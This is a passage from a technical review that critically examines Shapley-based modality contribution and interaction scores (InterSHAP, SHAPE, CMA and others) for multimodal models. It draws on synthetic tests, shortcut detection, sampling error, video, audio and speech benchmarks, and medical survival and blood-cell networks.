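Redundancy is a weaker test because the correct score depends on what the network learned. InterSHAP should be 0% for a network that reads only one copy and 33% for one that makes the best use of whichever copies remain. Swift and colleagues repeated these tests for their survival version of InterSHAP and got 99.7% for XOR and less than 1% for uniqueness. They also count redundancy as a success because the score fell within an expected range of 30–50%. That range matches the earlier experiments, but the design of the data doesn't require it.

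The measures give different results on random data because they quantify different things. The network's output still depends on its inputs, and the network gave its chosen class an average probability of about 80%. InterSHAP attributes 57.8% of this behaviour to interaction, while EMAP shows that interaction has almost no effect on performance. Both results can be correct, but a reader who saw only the 57.8% might think the network had learned to combine its inputs usefully.

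### SHAPE's negative score

SHAPE scores −47.1 on the redundant data. Duplicated inputs should produce a negative score, as in the earlier example (−50 points of accuracy), but Wenderoth and colleagues treat the result as a discrepancy and attribute it to masking and the calculation of base values. No other measure in the table indicates overlap with a negative number, so SHAPE's result is the most informative on this dataset.

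The match with −50 is less close than it looks, because these scores use F1 instead of accuracy. If the classes are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, random guesses score 50, but a constant answer scores only 33.3 (66.7 for one class and 0 for the other). Cooperation for the XOR formula should then be 100 − 50 − 50 + 33.3 = 33.3, and the published value is 33.1. The XOR network had an F1 of 94.4, so its cooperation should be 27.7, and the published value is 27.6.

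On this scale, perfect duplicates would score 100 − 100 − 100 + 33.3 = −66.7. If the network is almost perfect with both copies, a score of −47.1 means it averages about 90 with only one copy.

Wenderoth and colleagues' explanation fits two other results better. On random data, intact inputs should give an F1 of about 50. If blanking either input makes the answer constant, F1 falls to 33.3 and cooperation is 50 − 33.3 − 33.3 + 33.3 = 16.7, close to the published 15.1. Cooperation would be zero if it were calculated from accuracy instead. On the uniqueness data, the network's score of 16.5 suggests that blanking the useless modality lowered F1 to about 83, which would be a problem with the masking.

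InterSHAP's own breakdown for the redundancy network gives the interaction the opposite sign. The average probability of the predicted class rises from 0.50 to 0.98. One modality alone accounts for 0.27 of the rise, the other for 0.03, and interaction for +0.19. The two scores may have used different replacements for the missing modality, or the difference may come from measuring probability rather than F1. With one copy of the information missing, a network can still predict the right class but with much less confidence, so its probability falls far more than its F1.

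### Three and four modalities

InterSHAP on the synergy data fell from 98.0% to 64.1% as the number of modalities rose from two to four. Wenderoth and colleagues had expected it to stay about the same, and they offer two explanations. The first is that they define XOR for more than two modalities as "exactly one digit is 1", so once two digits are 1, the remaining digits don't affect the answer. The second is that the networks learned the larger tasks less well. The researchers also say they cannot rule out a fault in InterSHAP, which covers only interactions between pairs of modalities.

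The effect of the XOR definition can be calculated for a perfect network. The calculation assumes that the digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, that random draws replace missing digits, and that the score uses the probability of the correct class. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, so the network can only guess if even one digit is missing.

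| Modalities | Network's F1 | Published InterSHAP (%) | Perfect network, exactly one 1 (%) | Perfect network, parity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.4 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 76.4 | 64.1 | 87.5 | 66.7 |

The definition accounts for most of the fall at three modalities but only about a third of it at four. Incomplete learning is the most likely cause of the rest.

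The parity column shows that InterSHAP can fall because of how it is calculated. With three modalities, parity has a gain of 50 points, all of which requires every input. The pair indices add up to 75 points and the three main effects to −25. InterSHAP uses absolute values, so those 25 points are counted as single-modality contributions and the score is 75 / (75 + 25) = 75%. A lower InterSHAP after adding a modality is therefore poor evidence that a network combines its inputs less.

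### Classifiers that use only one modality

In August 2026, Hasić and colleagues tested attribution methods on classifiers built to depend on either the image or the text. They were introducing a method of their own, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which replaces the inputs with edited versions that change the classifier's answer. For one image and text, the steps are:

1. Two generative models, one for images and one for text, propose edits. The classifier's class scores steer the search towards edits that make its current answer less likely.
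2. The method keeps edited pairs that change the answer, provided the change survives when the image model adds noise to the picture and reconstructs it. It favours pairs close to the original.
3. It runs the classifier on four combinations: both originals, the original image with edited text, the edited image with original text, and both edited versions.
4. For each combination, it records the log-odds of the original answer against all the others, averaged over the edited pairs it kept.
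5. It computes the two solo gains and the cooperation score from these four values, then converts their absolute sizes into shares.

With two modalities, this is the Shapley–Taylor decomposition. CMA measures which modality would have to change to alter the classifier's decision, so the result depends on which edits the search finds. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier guides both the proposal and the selection of text edits, but only the selection of image edits.

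The test data pair a picture of a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing a second digit. The two digits are independent, and all 100 combinations are equally common. One classifier was trained to identify the digit in the picture and reached 95.4% accuracy, while another was trained to identify the digit in the text and reached 100%. Both consist of a small trained network on top of Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model from Google. Because the digits are independent, neither classifier can improve its predictions by using the input that contains the other digit.

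The table gives shares averaged over 100 inputs per classifier. "Correct" is how often a method ranked the right modality highest. SHAPE gives one result for the whole dataset, so it has no "Correct" rate.

| Method | Image classifier: image / text / interaction (%) | Correct (%) | Text classifier: image / text / interaction (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 83.9 / 16.1 / – | 94.3 | 77.3 / 22.7 / – | 12.0 |
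| KernelSHAP | 63.1 / 36.9 / – | 99.7 | 51.6 / 48.4 / – | 40.0 |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0 / 55.0 / – | 28.0 | 35.4 / 64.6 / – | 97.0 |
| EAGLE | 55.9 / 44.1 / – | 67.7 | 30.7 / 69.3 / – | 93.7 |
| MultiViz | 51.7 / 48.3 / – | 57.3 | 26.5 / 73.5 / – | 100.0 |
| InterSHAP | 91.2 / 1.8 / 7.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 / 91.9 / 6.1 | 100.0 |
| SHAPE | 10.0 / 2.2 / 87.8 | – | 4.2 / 91.6 / 4.2 | – |
| CMA | 87.7 / 4.9 / 7.3 | 100.0 | 4.8 / 88.5 / 6.7 | 100.0 |

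Testing the scores on only one of these classifiers would have been misleading. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it, does well on the image classifier but also favours the image when only the text matters. MM-SHAP usually gives text the larger share for both classifiers, so it is right 97% of the time on the text classifier but only 28% on the image classifier, possibly because it adds up absolute values over many small pieces of input.

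InterSHAP and CMA treat each modality as a single player, and both identified the dominant modality every time. InterSHAP also gave the useless modality the smaller share in both tests. The generated edits were not measurably better than InterSHAP at finding the dominant modality.

#### Did the removal method cause the 87.8%?

SHAPE attributes 87.8% of the image classifier's performance to interaction, although the text contains no information about the answer. The removal method seems the most likely cause, and this can be partly tested with the published numbers.

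Guessing among ten equally common digits gives 10% accuracy, so the classifier's gain is 85.4 points. If the three shares divide this gain, the image alone accounts for 8.5 points. Removing the text would then cut accuracy from 95.4% to about 18.5%. (The shares can't be Shapley values with C alongside them, because C would then have to exceed 600 points.)

The replacement text must have caused that fall by disrupting the classifier, because the original text carried no information about the digit in the picture. CMA supports this explanation. It replaced the text with edited records that resembled real ones and found an interaction of only 7.3%.

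Hu and colleagues designed SHAPE to fill a missing modality with zeros, and Swift and colleagues show that using zeros can raise the InterSHAP score. They tested one of their brain-tumour networks, which joins the modalities through cross-attention, on the same patients with three kinds of replacement. InterSHAP was 3.03% when they replaced missing inputs with the average, 3.51% when they shuffled them and 12.13% when they used zeros.

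On the text classifier, SHAPE gives sensible results. By the same calculation, removing the picture lowers accuracy only from 100% to about 92%. Blank text may be a much stranger input than a blank picture for a network built on a language model.

The evidence for disruption is therefore strong, but it doesn't show that zeros in particular cause it. Rerunning SHAPE on the image classifier with text from other examples instead of zeros could settle this. If the zeros are the cause, accuracy without the matching text should stay near 95% and the interaction should almost disappear.

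#### A test that a score cannot fail

Hasić and colleagues also corrupted one modality in steps of 10% and found that CMA's attribution shifted to the other. This is weaker evidence than the biased classifiers provide, because a completely corrupted modality is the same in all four combinations, so its solo gain and the interaction are zero by construction. They acknowledge this and say the experiment shows sensitivity to corruption, not faithfulness.

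### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Hasić and colleagues planted three:

- a small marker in the corner of 2% of the digit pictures, indicating the digit 0
- a line naming a site in 2% of the text records, indicating the digit
- a hospital mark on 6% of the chest X-rays in a dataset called OpenI, indicating "abnormal"

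They then showed the classifiers inputs where the shortcut contradicted the other evidence. The classifiers followed the shortcut in 83%, 77% and 97% of cases, and the detection test used only those cases.

CMA detects shortcuts by comparing each input's two solo gains and cooperation score with those of a reference group, and flags the input if it is far from its 25th-nearest neighbour. This works when a shortcut changes which modality the classifier relies on. On the X-rays, the text's average share was 72% without the shortcut, and the image's was 78% with it.

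CMA's AUC for separating shortcut cases from ordinary ones was 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. InterSHAP scored almost the same, at 0.985 and 1.000, while MM-SHAP scored below chance, at 0.438 and 0.360. With a threshold that flags the most unusual 10% of inputs, CMA detected every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

CMA's extra computation is worthwhile when an analyst needs to find the shortcut inside the input. The overlap between its edits and the planted image marks scored 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of the other methods scored 0.56 and 0.15. But CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics card, or 12 to 20 hours for 1,000 inputs. A two-modality Shapley calculation needs only four classifier runs per input.

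These detection rates come from very small groups of at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-rays of each type. The shortcuts were also rare by design, which made them easy to recognise as unusual. If half of a hospital's abnormal X-rays carried its mark, reliance on the mark would look normal. A text shortcut in a model that already relies on text might not change the modality shares much either. Hasić and colleagues warn that common shortcuts may go undetected and that unusual inputs may be legitimate. Tests with planted shortcuts can establish that a method detects a known type of failure, but not how many real shortcuts it would miss.

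### Sampling error

Even a score that passes all these tests is an estimate from a limited number of examples. For a fixed network and an accuracy-based score, the error is easy to estimate. Let r be 1 when the network is right about an example and 0 when it is wrong. C is then the average over the test set of

r(both) − r(1) − r(2) + r(neither),

and its standard error is the standard deviation of this quantity divided by the square root of the number of examples. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points with 138 examples, 2.3 with 686 and 1.1 with 3,262. A 95% margin is about twice as wide.

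For scores that aren't simple averages, an analyst can resample the test examples and recompute the score each time. Swift and colleagues did this 1,000 times with 115 patients. Their cross-attention network had an InterSHAP score 1.79 points lower than early fusion, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 3.12 for the difference. For a third design, the difference was 0.37 points, and the interval included zero.

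These intervals account only for the choice of patients. Replacing missing inputs with zeros instead of averages changed the cross-attention score by 9.1 points, five times the difference between the two designs. Scores that vary little across training runs can also be quite different on the test set. The early-fusion network's InterSHAP was 1.05% in ten-fold cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but 4.82% on the 115 test patients.

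#### Conformal Shapley intervals

In February 2026, Chandy and colleagues proposed intervals for a modality's contribution to a single new prediction. They are based on conformal inference, which uses held-out data to set intervals without assuming a particular distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Split the data into a training half and a calibration half.
2. Train a predictor on every subset of modalities, using the training half.
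3. For each calibration example, compute every modality's Shapley value from the reduction in prediction error.
4. Fit curves that predict the low and high quantiles of those Shapley values from the example's features. For a new example, the interval runs from one curve to the other.

The interval is guaranteed to contain the new example's Shapley value with at least a chosen probability, minus a correction for the smoothing of the curves. Unlike the standard error of an average, the interval reflects how much the value varies between individual examples. If an MRI scan helps greatly with some patients and not at all with others, the interval can stay wide however much data the hospital collects, even though the average contribution is known precisely.

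Chandy and colleagues used the intervals to choose modalities for each example, ranking them by the upper end of each interval. On artificial data with ten modalities, predictions from a few selected modalities were almost as good as predictions from all ten. On handwritten digits cut into nine patches, the method chose the central patch most often when limited to one, but chose other patches for some images. For 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, predictions of a cognitive score improved with up to two of three brain measures, then levelled off or got slightly worse when the third was added.

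These experiments show that the intervals are useful for selection. The results don't include how often the intervals contained the true Shapley value, which is what the guarantee covers. Ranking by the upper end of the interval also favours a modality with widely varying effects over one with a modest, steady benefit.

The Alzheimer's study also includes 36 significance tests, covering three brain measures in each of 12 groups of people. For men, the p-values for tau protein and MRI are both 1.00. The test is one-sided, so p-values this high mean that the estimated contributions are well below zero. The test also treats points on one fitted curve as separate observations, which ignores the error in the curve. The subgroup differences are best treated as hypotheses.

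#### When the test set is too small

In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (November 2026) show how quickly small datasets become a problem. They used InterSHAP to check whether an added training objective made networks combine their modalities more, training with and without it from 15 random seeds on each of four datasets.

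| Dataset | Test examples | InterSHAP without (%) | InterSHAP with (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (intensive-care records) | 3,262 | 1.34 | 2.54 | 0.003 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour in videos) | 1,058 | 5.78 | 7.32 | 0.018 |
| MOSI (sentiment in videos) | 686 | too variable to compare | too variable to compare | – |
| MUSTARD (sarcasm in videos) | 138 | too variable to compare | too variable to compare | – |

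Even on the two larger datasets, one training run of each kind would not have been enough. The t-statistics imply that the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on UR-FUNNY and 1.3 on MIMIC. If those differences are normally distributed, about one pair in four on UR-FUNNY and one in six on MIMIC would have shown a difference with the wrong sign.

Wen and colleagues attribute the unreliable results mainly to the number of test examples. That is plausible, but the four datasets also differ in task and content. Repeating the UR-FUNNY analysis on random subsets of 686 and 138 examples would isolate the effect of sample size. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected and how much the score varies between examples and training runs. Swift and colleagues, for example, could distinguish two designs with only 115 patients.

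### Checklist

1. Run the scoring code on formulas for XOR, duplicated inputs and one useful input. With balanced classes and accuracy as the value function, C should be +50, −50 and 0 points if the formula makes the best use of the inputs that remain.
2. Train one classifier that needs only the first modality and another that needs only the second. The score should pick the right modality both times.
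3. Blank the useless modality in each classifier. If accuracy falls sharply, change the removal method before scoring anything else.
4. Score the real network under two removal methods, and don't interpret a difference between models that is smaller than the gap between the methods.
5. Resample the test examples to get an interval for every score, including C.
6. For a claim about an architecture or training method, repeat the training with several seeds and compare matched runs.

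## What the scores show about recent multimodal models

Researchers have recently scored models that answer questions from video, sound and text, models that transcribe speech, and models that make medical predictions. The studies use different value functions and removal methods, so a 40% share in one doesn't mean the same as a 40% share in another. One study published the accuracy for every coalition, so readers can recalculate its scores under a different convention.

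### Video, audio and text

In most datasets one modality carries more information than the others, so a model may have good reason to rely on it. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tried to remove this difference in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*. Each example presents the same subject, such as a barking dog or a ticking clock, in a video, a sound recording and a written passage. People given any one of the three alone recognised the subject 93–95% of the time. A multiple-choice question then asks for a fact about the subject. Three wrong options would be right for other subjects, and a fifth option lets the model abstain.

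The researchers remove a modality by replacing it with material about a different subject. They ran ten models on all eight coalitions for 255 questions, once with real recordings and once with AI-generated ones. The value function is accuracy, judged against the answer human annotators thought the evidence supported. The table gives Shapley values in percentage points, recalculated from the accuracies on the AI-generated version. They match the published values, which have two decimal places. The last column changes one assumption, explained below.

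| Model | Accuracy with all three replaced (%) | Video | Audio | Text | Audio, with a 20% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16.1 | 28.0 | 13.7 | 33.1 | 12.4 |
| Phi-4 | 19.6 | 24.2 | 5.8 | 36.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60.0 | 17.8 | −7.2 | 25.9 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 81.8 | 7.4 | −24.2 | 24.8 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 65.1 | 11.7 | −6.4 | 20.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 61.4 | 15.4 | −3.3 | 20.3 | 10.5 |

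Text has the highest score in all ten models, and audio has a negative score in seven. Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that audio is "actively detrimental in most models".

The negative scores come mostly from a change in what counts as a right answer. In seven of the eight coalitions, the right answer is nearly always the fact about the original subject. When all three inputs are replacements, the right answer is to abstain in about 98% of cases. Gemini 2.0 abstains readily, so it scores 81.8% with nothing original and only 10.2% when the audio alone is original. Restoring the audio therefore seems to lower the score by 72 points, and a third of that drop goes into audio's Shapley value.

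The last column keeps the other seven accuracies but sets V(∅) to 20%, the rate for guessing among five options. Audio then has a positive score in all ten models except Gemini 2.0. The new baseline changes all three of a model's scores by the same amount, so text leads by as much as before. It also removes an odd advantage for VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4, whose published audio scores look good partly because these models rarely abstain when they should.

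Audio contributes little in these models, but there is little evidence that it hurts performance. On average across the ten models, restoring the original audio adds 4.3 points when only the text is original, 1.8 points when only the video is, and 0.7 points when both are.

The baseline also changes the sign of two of the three cooperation scores. With the published accuracies, the average Shapley interaction index is +9.7 points for audio and text, +7.2 for audio and video, and −17.2 for video and text. With a 20% baseline, they become −6.6, −9.1 and −33.5. Negative scores make more sense here, because all three inputs identify the same subject by design.

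The finding that text contributes most is better supported. Replacing only the text lowers scores by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the video and 0.7 for the audio. The difference between text and audio is statistically significant for all ten models, and the difference between text and video is significant for six. But the researchers acknowledge that the passages may contain clues beyond the subject's identity. GPT-4o-mini also received a written description of the audio instead of the sound. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

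### How the question format changes the scores

The answer options stay in place in every coalition and also give the model information. If two of the three inputs are replacements, the inputs can depict three different subjects. The model can probably tell from the options which input to trust, because the answers for the two replacement subjects will usually be missing from the list.

Al Nazi and colleagues tested the two Qwen models without answer options. With two inputs replaced, accuracy fell from about 66% to about 6%. They report that the order of the modalities stayed the same, but this holds only when one input is replaced. Keeping only the original text gave the highest accuracy with options but the lowest without them, between 0.8% and 4.3%. The large gain from text alone in the main experiment therefore depends on the multiple-choice format.

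The answer options had a similar effect in Pollard and Wray's video experiments, which treated them as a separate modality. On 50 questions from EgoSchema, masking the options cut LLaVA-Video's accuracy from 72% to 14%. Masking the question instead raised accuracy from 72% to 76%, or two more correct answers. The model could apparently choose an answer by matching the options to the video without seeing the question.

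Pollard and Wray then added wrong options taken from other questions. As the number of options rose, so did the average influence of a video frame relative to a word in the options. Masking gave a more mixed picture for VideoLLaMA3. With ten extra options, losing the video cost it 40 points on EgoSchema, up from 26, but 15 points on LVBench, down from 20. (The paper gives the new losses as percentages, apparently meaning points.)

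#### Music and speech

The music study described earlier, *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, gives sound 23% of the influence on Qwen-Audio's multiple-choice answers. When the researchers asked the same model to describe the recordings instead, sound's share rose to 73%. (The paper prints "0.73%", but its other shares are fractions of 1.)

Some of this rise probably reflects a real change in the task. The paper cites evidence that text-only language models do as well on this benchmark as models that receive the audio. Two of the four options are often unrelated to the question, so a model can rule them out and reach 50% by guessing between the other two, which it can't do when it has to write a description.

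How the researchers divided the input could also have raised audio's share. In the multiple-choice test, they cut the audio into as many segments as the prompt had text tokens. They kept that number of segments for the description task, although a request to describe a clip is presumably much shorter. Because the score adds up absolute values, many audio segments and few text tokens favour audio. Treating audio and text as one player each would show how much of the increase remains.

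*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) used a different method, attribution patching, and also found that text dominates in Qwen2-Audio-7B. Attribution patching estimates how much each internal component affects the output. Text contributed 3.29 and audio 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1. A simple classifier could read the speaker's gender from the audio encoder's internal representation with 100% accuracy, and this information reached the language model, but the model made little use of it.

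Text doesn't contribute the most in every task, even within one system. In *Lluna*, audio has the largest average contribution on the SIMS dataset, text on MOSI, and clinical data in the dementia task.

### Sound and lip movements

Speech recognition allows a cleaner test of whether models adjust their balance between modalities, because researchers can add noise to the sound and leave the video alone. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) scored six models that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. Their value function is the log probability of each token in the model's own transcript, whether or not the transcript is correct. They replaced missing audio and video features with zeros, sampled 2,000 coalitions, and converted the absolute Shapley values into shares as MM-SHAP does.

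On LRS3, a set of TED talks, sound had 63–73% of the influence in most of the models when the recording was clean. The researchers then added babble, the noise of many people talking. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, sound's share fell to 39–46%. They also scored four of the models on LRS2, which consists of BBC programmes:

| Model | Sound's share, clean (%) | Equal speech and noise (%) | Noise ten times stronger (%) |
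|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4 | 62.2 | 46.0 |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9 | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7 | 93.1 | 88.3 |

Auto-AVSR barely changes its balance between sound and video as noise increases, on either dataset. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to its fusion step, which applies the same learned weights however noisy the sound is. They also conclude that the balance depends on the architecture, not the dataset, but Whisper-Flamingo is a clear exception. With the strongest noise, sound's share is 40% on LRS3 and 88% on LRS2, which they explain by its video encoder having been fine-tuned only on LRS3.

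Sound keeps around 40% of the influence even when it is barely intelligible, but this doesn't establish the persistent bias towards audio that the researchers see. The shares are calculated from absolute values, so noise that pushes a model towards the wrong word counts as much as speech that helps it find the right one. Sampling error may also pull the shares towards 50%, and the researchers' estimates varied most in heavy noise when they used fewer samples. Averaging the signed Shapley values, which the method already computes, would show whether the noisy sound still helps.

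A modality's share of the influence also differs from its effect on accuracy. With clean speech, lip movements had 27–37% of the influence on most models' output, but removing them left the word error rate almost unchanged. Removing the sound made the error rate 10 to 100 times higher in most models. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, the two models that had also trained on lip-reading without sound, had smaller increases. Some of the increase in the other models is therefore probably because they had never learned to process silent video.

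#### Changes during a sentence

Cappellazzo and colleagues divided the output for the 20 longest utterances into five parts to see how the balance between sound and video changed through a transcript. On clean speech, sound's share rose from 65% to 71% in Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% in Omni-AVSR, but varied by less than 3 points in AV-HuBERT. In heavy noise, Whisper-Flamingo and Omni-AVSR relied on sound least in the middle of the utterance and most at the end.

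The researchers suggest that the words already transcribed help these models interpret noisy sound. Every coalition includes those words, so the scores don't measure their influence. Repeating the analysis with the earlier words as a third player would test this explanation. The sample is also small, with only 20 utterances for comparing five parts of a sentence.

The audio share depended much more on the noise than on the transcript's accuracy. Omni-AVSR's audio share stayed at 45–46% in the heaviest noise and 60–65% in moderate noise, regardless of how many words it got wrong. At the same volume, music and environmental sounds led to error rates of 2.6–7.8%, compared with 26.3–40.9% for babble, and the models shifted less towards the video.

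### Brain tumours: inputs that mostly add

Medical researchers often credit the success of multimodal models to interactions between the inputs. Swift and colleagues tested this on their brain-tumour networks, which predict survival from tissue slides and gene activity. Of the 575 patients, 195 died during follow-up. They computed the interaction scores on 115 held-out patients, using the network's log-risk score (the logarithm of a patient's relative risk of death) as the value function and replacing a missing input with its average representation.

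The concordance index in the table is the share of patient pairs that a network ranks correctly by survival time, so random guessing would give about 0.5.

| Fusion design | Concordance | Slides (%) | Gene activity (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.636 | 42.2 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 3.0 |
| Bilinear | 0.819 | 36.8 | 59.5 | 3.7 |
| Gated | 0.807 | 43.7 | 51.8 | 4.5 |

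Interaction is small in all four designs. For cross-attention, it stayed small with shuffling and rose sharply only with zeros, as described earlier. The code also correctly returned zero interaction for a late-fusion network that only adds two separate risk scores.

As explained earlier, the paper's two-modality formulas count part of the interaction twice. In an XOR task, they would give each input half of the gain and the interaction another half, so interaction would score 33%. Swift and colleagues report 99.7% on their XOR data, so their code probably doesn't follow the printed formulas. If the brain-tumour results did use those formulas, a consistent calculation would raise interaction to roughly 5–10%, still a small part of the total.

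The result also depends on the scale. Suppose the slides add 0.4 to a patient's log-risk, gene activity adds 0.6, and the two don't interact. The patient's relative risk is then 1 with neither input, 1.49 with the slides, 1.82 with gene activity and 2.72 with both. Interaction accounts for 24% of the rise from 1 to 2.72, but none of the rise in log-risk. Swift and colleagues used the logarithm to exclude interaction that comes only from the exponential. "Additive" here therefore means that each input multiplies a patient's risk by an amount that doesn't depend on the other input.

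The bilinear network may show low interaction only because its factors vary little around their averages. It multiplies the two representations together, so its low interaction seems to be the best evidence that the data need little interaction, but a product can be almost additive. For example, if each factor averages 1 and both are 1.1 for a particular patient, the product rises from 1 to 1.21. Each factor alone accounts for 0.10 of that rise and their interaction for 0.01, or about 5%.

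Another possibility, which the researchers raise, is that the slide and gene encoders removed interactions before fusion. The slide encoder had been trained on ordinary photographs, and the researchers averaged its output over all the patches of a slide. A detail in one small region that matters only alongside a certain gene could easily disappear in that average.

The main finding is that the better networks had less interaction between modalities. This is based on four designs, three of which performed almost equally well. The rank correlation between performance and interaction is −0.80, but with four designs, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time.

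Swift and colleagues also found that patients with above-median interaction scores lived for a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the rest. They rightly warn against using the score as a prognostic marker. The score is calculated from the network's own risk predictions, so some correlation with survival is expected.

### Blood cells and intensive care

The blood-cell networks of Wenderoth and colleagues had even less interaction on the probability scale. Intermediate fusion had an InterSHAP score of 1.5%, between the early-fusion and late-fusion scores given earlier. In the two common cell types, RNA accounted for nearly all of the rise in the predicted class's probability. Interaction contributed more in the two rare types, especially B-cell progenitors.

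Rare classes start from a low probability, where inputs that simply add on the logit scale can seem to cooperate. The published averages allow a rough check of this effect:

| Probability of the predicted class | Neither | RNA only | Protein only | Both, if logits add | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cell progenitors | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Monocyte progenitors | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

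The scale explains most of the apparent interaction for monocyte progenitors but little of it for B-cell progenitors, so the network does seem to combine RNA and protein to recognise the latter. The size of the effect is uncertain because Wenderoth and colleagues grouped cells by the network's prediction, which selects cells whose probability happened to be high with both inputs present. Grouping by true cell type would avoid this problem.

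They also scored two models on MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care records. The inputs are 24 hours of physiological measurements and five fixed facts about the patient, such as age. The tasks are to predict whether a patient has a diagnosis from a certain group and to predict mortality in six categories. The first model is a standard baseline, and the second, MVAE, combines the two inputs in a shared probabilistic representation.

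| | Diagnosis, baseline | Diagnosis, MVAE | Mortality, baseline | Mortality, MVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP (%) | 1.2 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Loss under EMAP (F1 points) | 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| SHAPE cooperation (F1 points) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

MVAE has clearly more interaction on the diagnosis task. On mortality, the difference of 1.3 points is smaller than MVAE's standard deviation of 2.8. (The paper's table caption says that the baseline has more interaction, but the numbers and the main text say the opposite.)

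A high InterSHAP score does not necessarily mean that interaction between modalities improves a model's predictions. In mortality prediction, interaction accounts for 11% of the changes in the baseline's output, but using EMAP to remove all interaction slightly improved its F1 score.

### Which results can be compared

| Task | Value function | Replacement for missing input | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
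| Questions on video, audio and text | accuracy, with abstention correct when nothing is original | material about another subject | signed points |
| Video questions | logit of the correct answer | zeros or blank text | shares of absolute values |
| Music questions | logits of the model's own answer | zeros or mask tokens | shares of absolute values |
| Speech recognition | log probability of the model's own transcript | zeros | shares of absolute values |
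| Brain-tumour survival | log-risk | average representation | shares, with absolute values taken for each patient |
| Blood cells and intensive care | class probability | masked input | shares, with absolute values taken after averaging |

Comparisons within a row, such as one speech model at two noise levels, are the safest. Only broad patterns are worth comparing between rows. Text dominates in most of the question-answering models, whether the measure is accuracy, output shares or attribution patching. Interaction is small in most of the medical networks, as it was for the 2022 sentiment networks scored with SHAPE. The negative audio scores and the exact sizes of the shares depend much more on the method than these patterns do.

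### Is low cooperation due to the task, the model or the measure?

Both the task and the model can affect the InterSHAP score. The same baseline design scores 1.2% for diagnosis and 11.0% for mortality, with the same kinds of input from the same dataset. Switching to MVAE raises the diagnosis score to 6.8% on the same data.

The training method can have a similar effect. *MSCR* compares ordinary training with a second method on the same architectures. With the second method, InterSHAP rises from 5.2% to 10.3% on CREMA-D (emotion recognition), from 4.7% to 9.2% on AVE (event recognition) and from 12.1% to 18.2% on UCF101 (action recognition). A low score after ordinary training therefore depends partly on the training method, not only on the data.

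The networks fuse the two representations with a single linear layer, so all the measured interaction may come from converting logits into probabilities, as with late fusion in the blood-cell study. The measured interaction therefore doesn't prove that the networks learned to combine their inputs in a more complex way. Repeating the comparison with logits would settle the question.

The scores can also change greatly when only the measure changes. Filling missing inputs with zeros quadrupled the interaction score of a brain-tumour network, and using a different baseline reversed the sign of audio's cooperation with text and video.

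Adding a known interaction to the data would help to separate these explanations. In the brain-tumour study, the researchers could add one weak signal to the slide images and another to the gene data, then simulate survival times that depend on whether the two signals match. If a network learned this rule and its interaction score rose, neither the architecture nor the measure would be a good explanation for the low score on the real data. If it learned the rule but the score stayed low, the measure would be at fault. If it failed to learn the rule, the researchers could add the signals after the encoders instead, to test whether the encoders had removed them.

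## Using the scores to change how a model is trained

Researchers also use these scores to improve training. Some compute them during training to find a modality that needs more training. This addresses modality imbalance, also called modality dominance, in which joint training leaves the weaker modalities undertrained. Others compute the scores afterwards to judge whether a new training method has made the network combine its inputs more.

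### Why one modality falls behind

*BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem for a network that joins the outputs of separate encoders and passes them to one linear layer. Each class score is then a sum of one term per modality. Training adjusts every encoder according to the network's remaining error, which for the correct class is 1 minus its predicted probability. Suppose the audio is easy to learn and soon raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.95. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the video encoder's training signal shrinks to a tenth of what it was, although that encoder has learned very little.

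On CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips of actors expressing six emotions, they found that both encoders in the joint network did worse than encoders trained alone, and that video fell further behind than audio. In a similar test, *PDMP* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.17% accuracy for a video-only network but 58.83% for a network with both video and audio.

### Scoring each training example

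*Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023), whose writers include all three SHAPE authors, used a Shapley-based score to adjust training but did not score each example separately. Shortly afterwards, *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023; presented at CVPR 2024) introduced the use of Shapley values for individual training examples.

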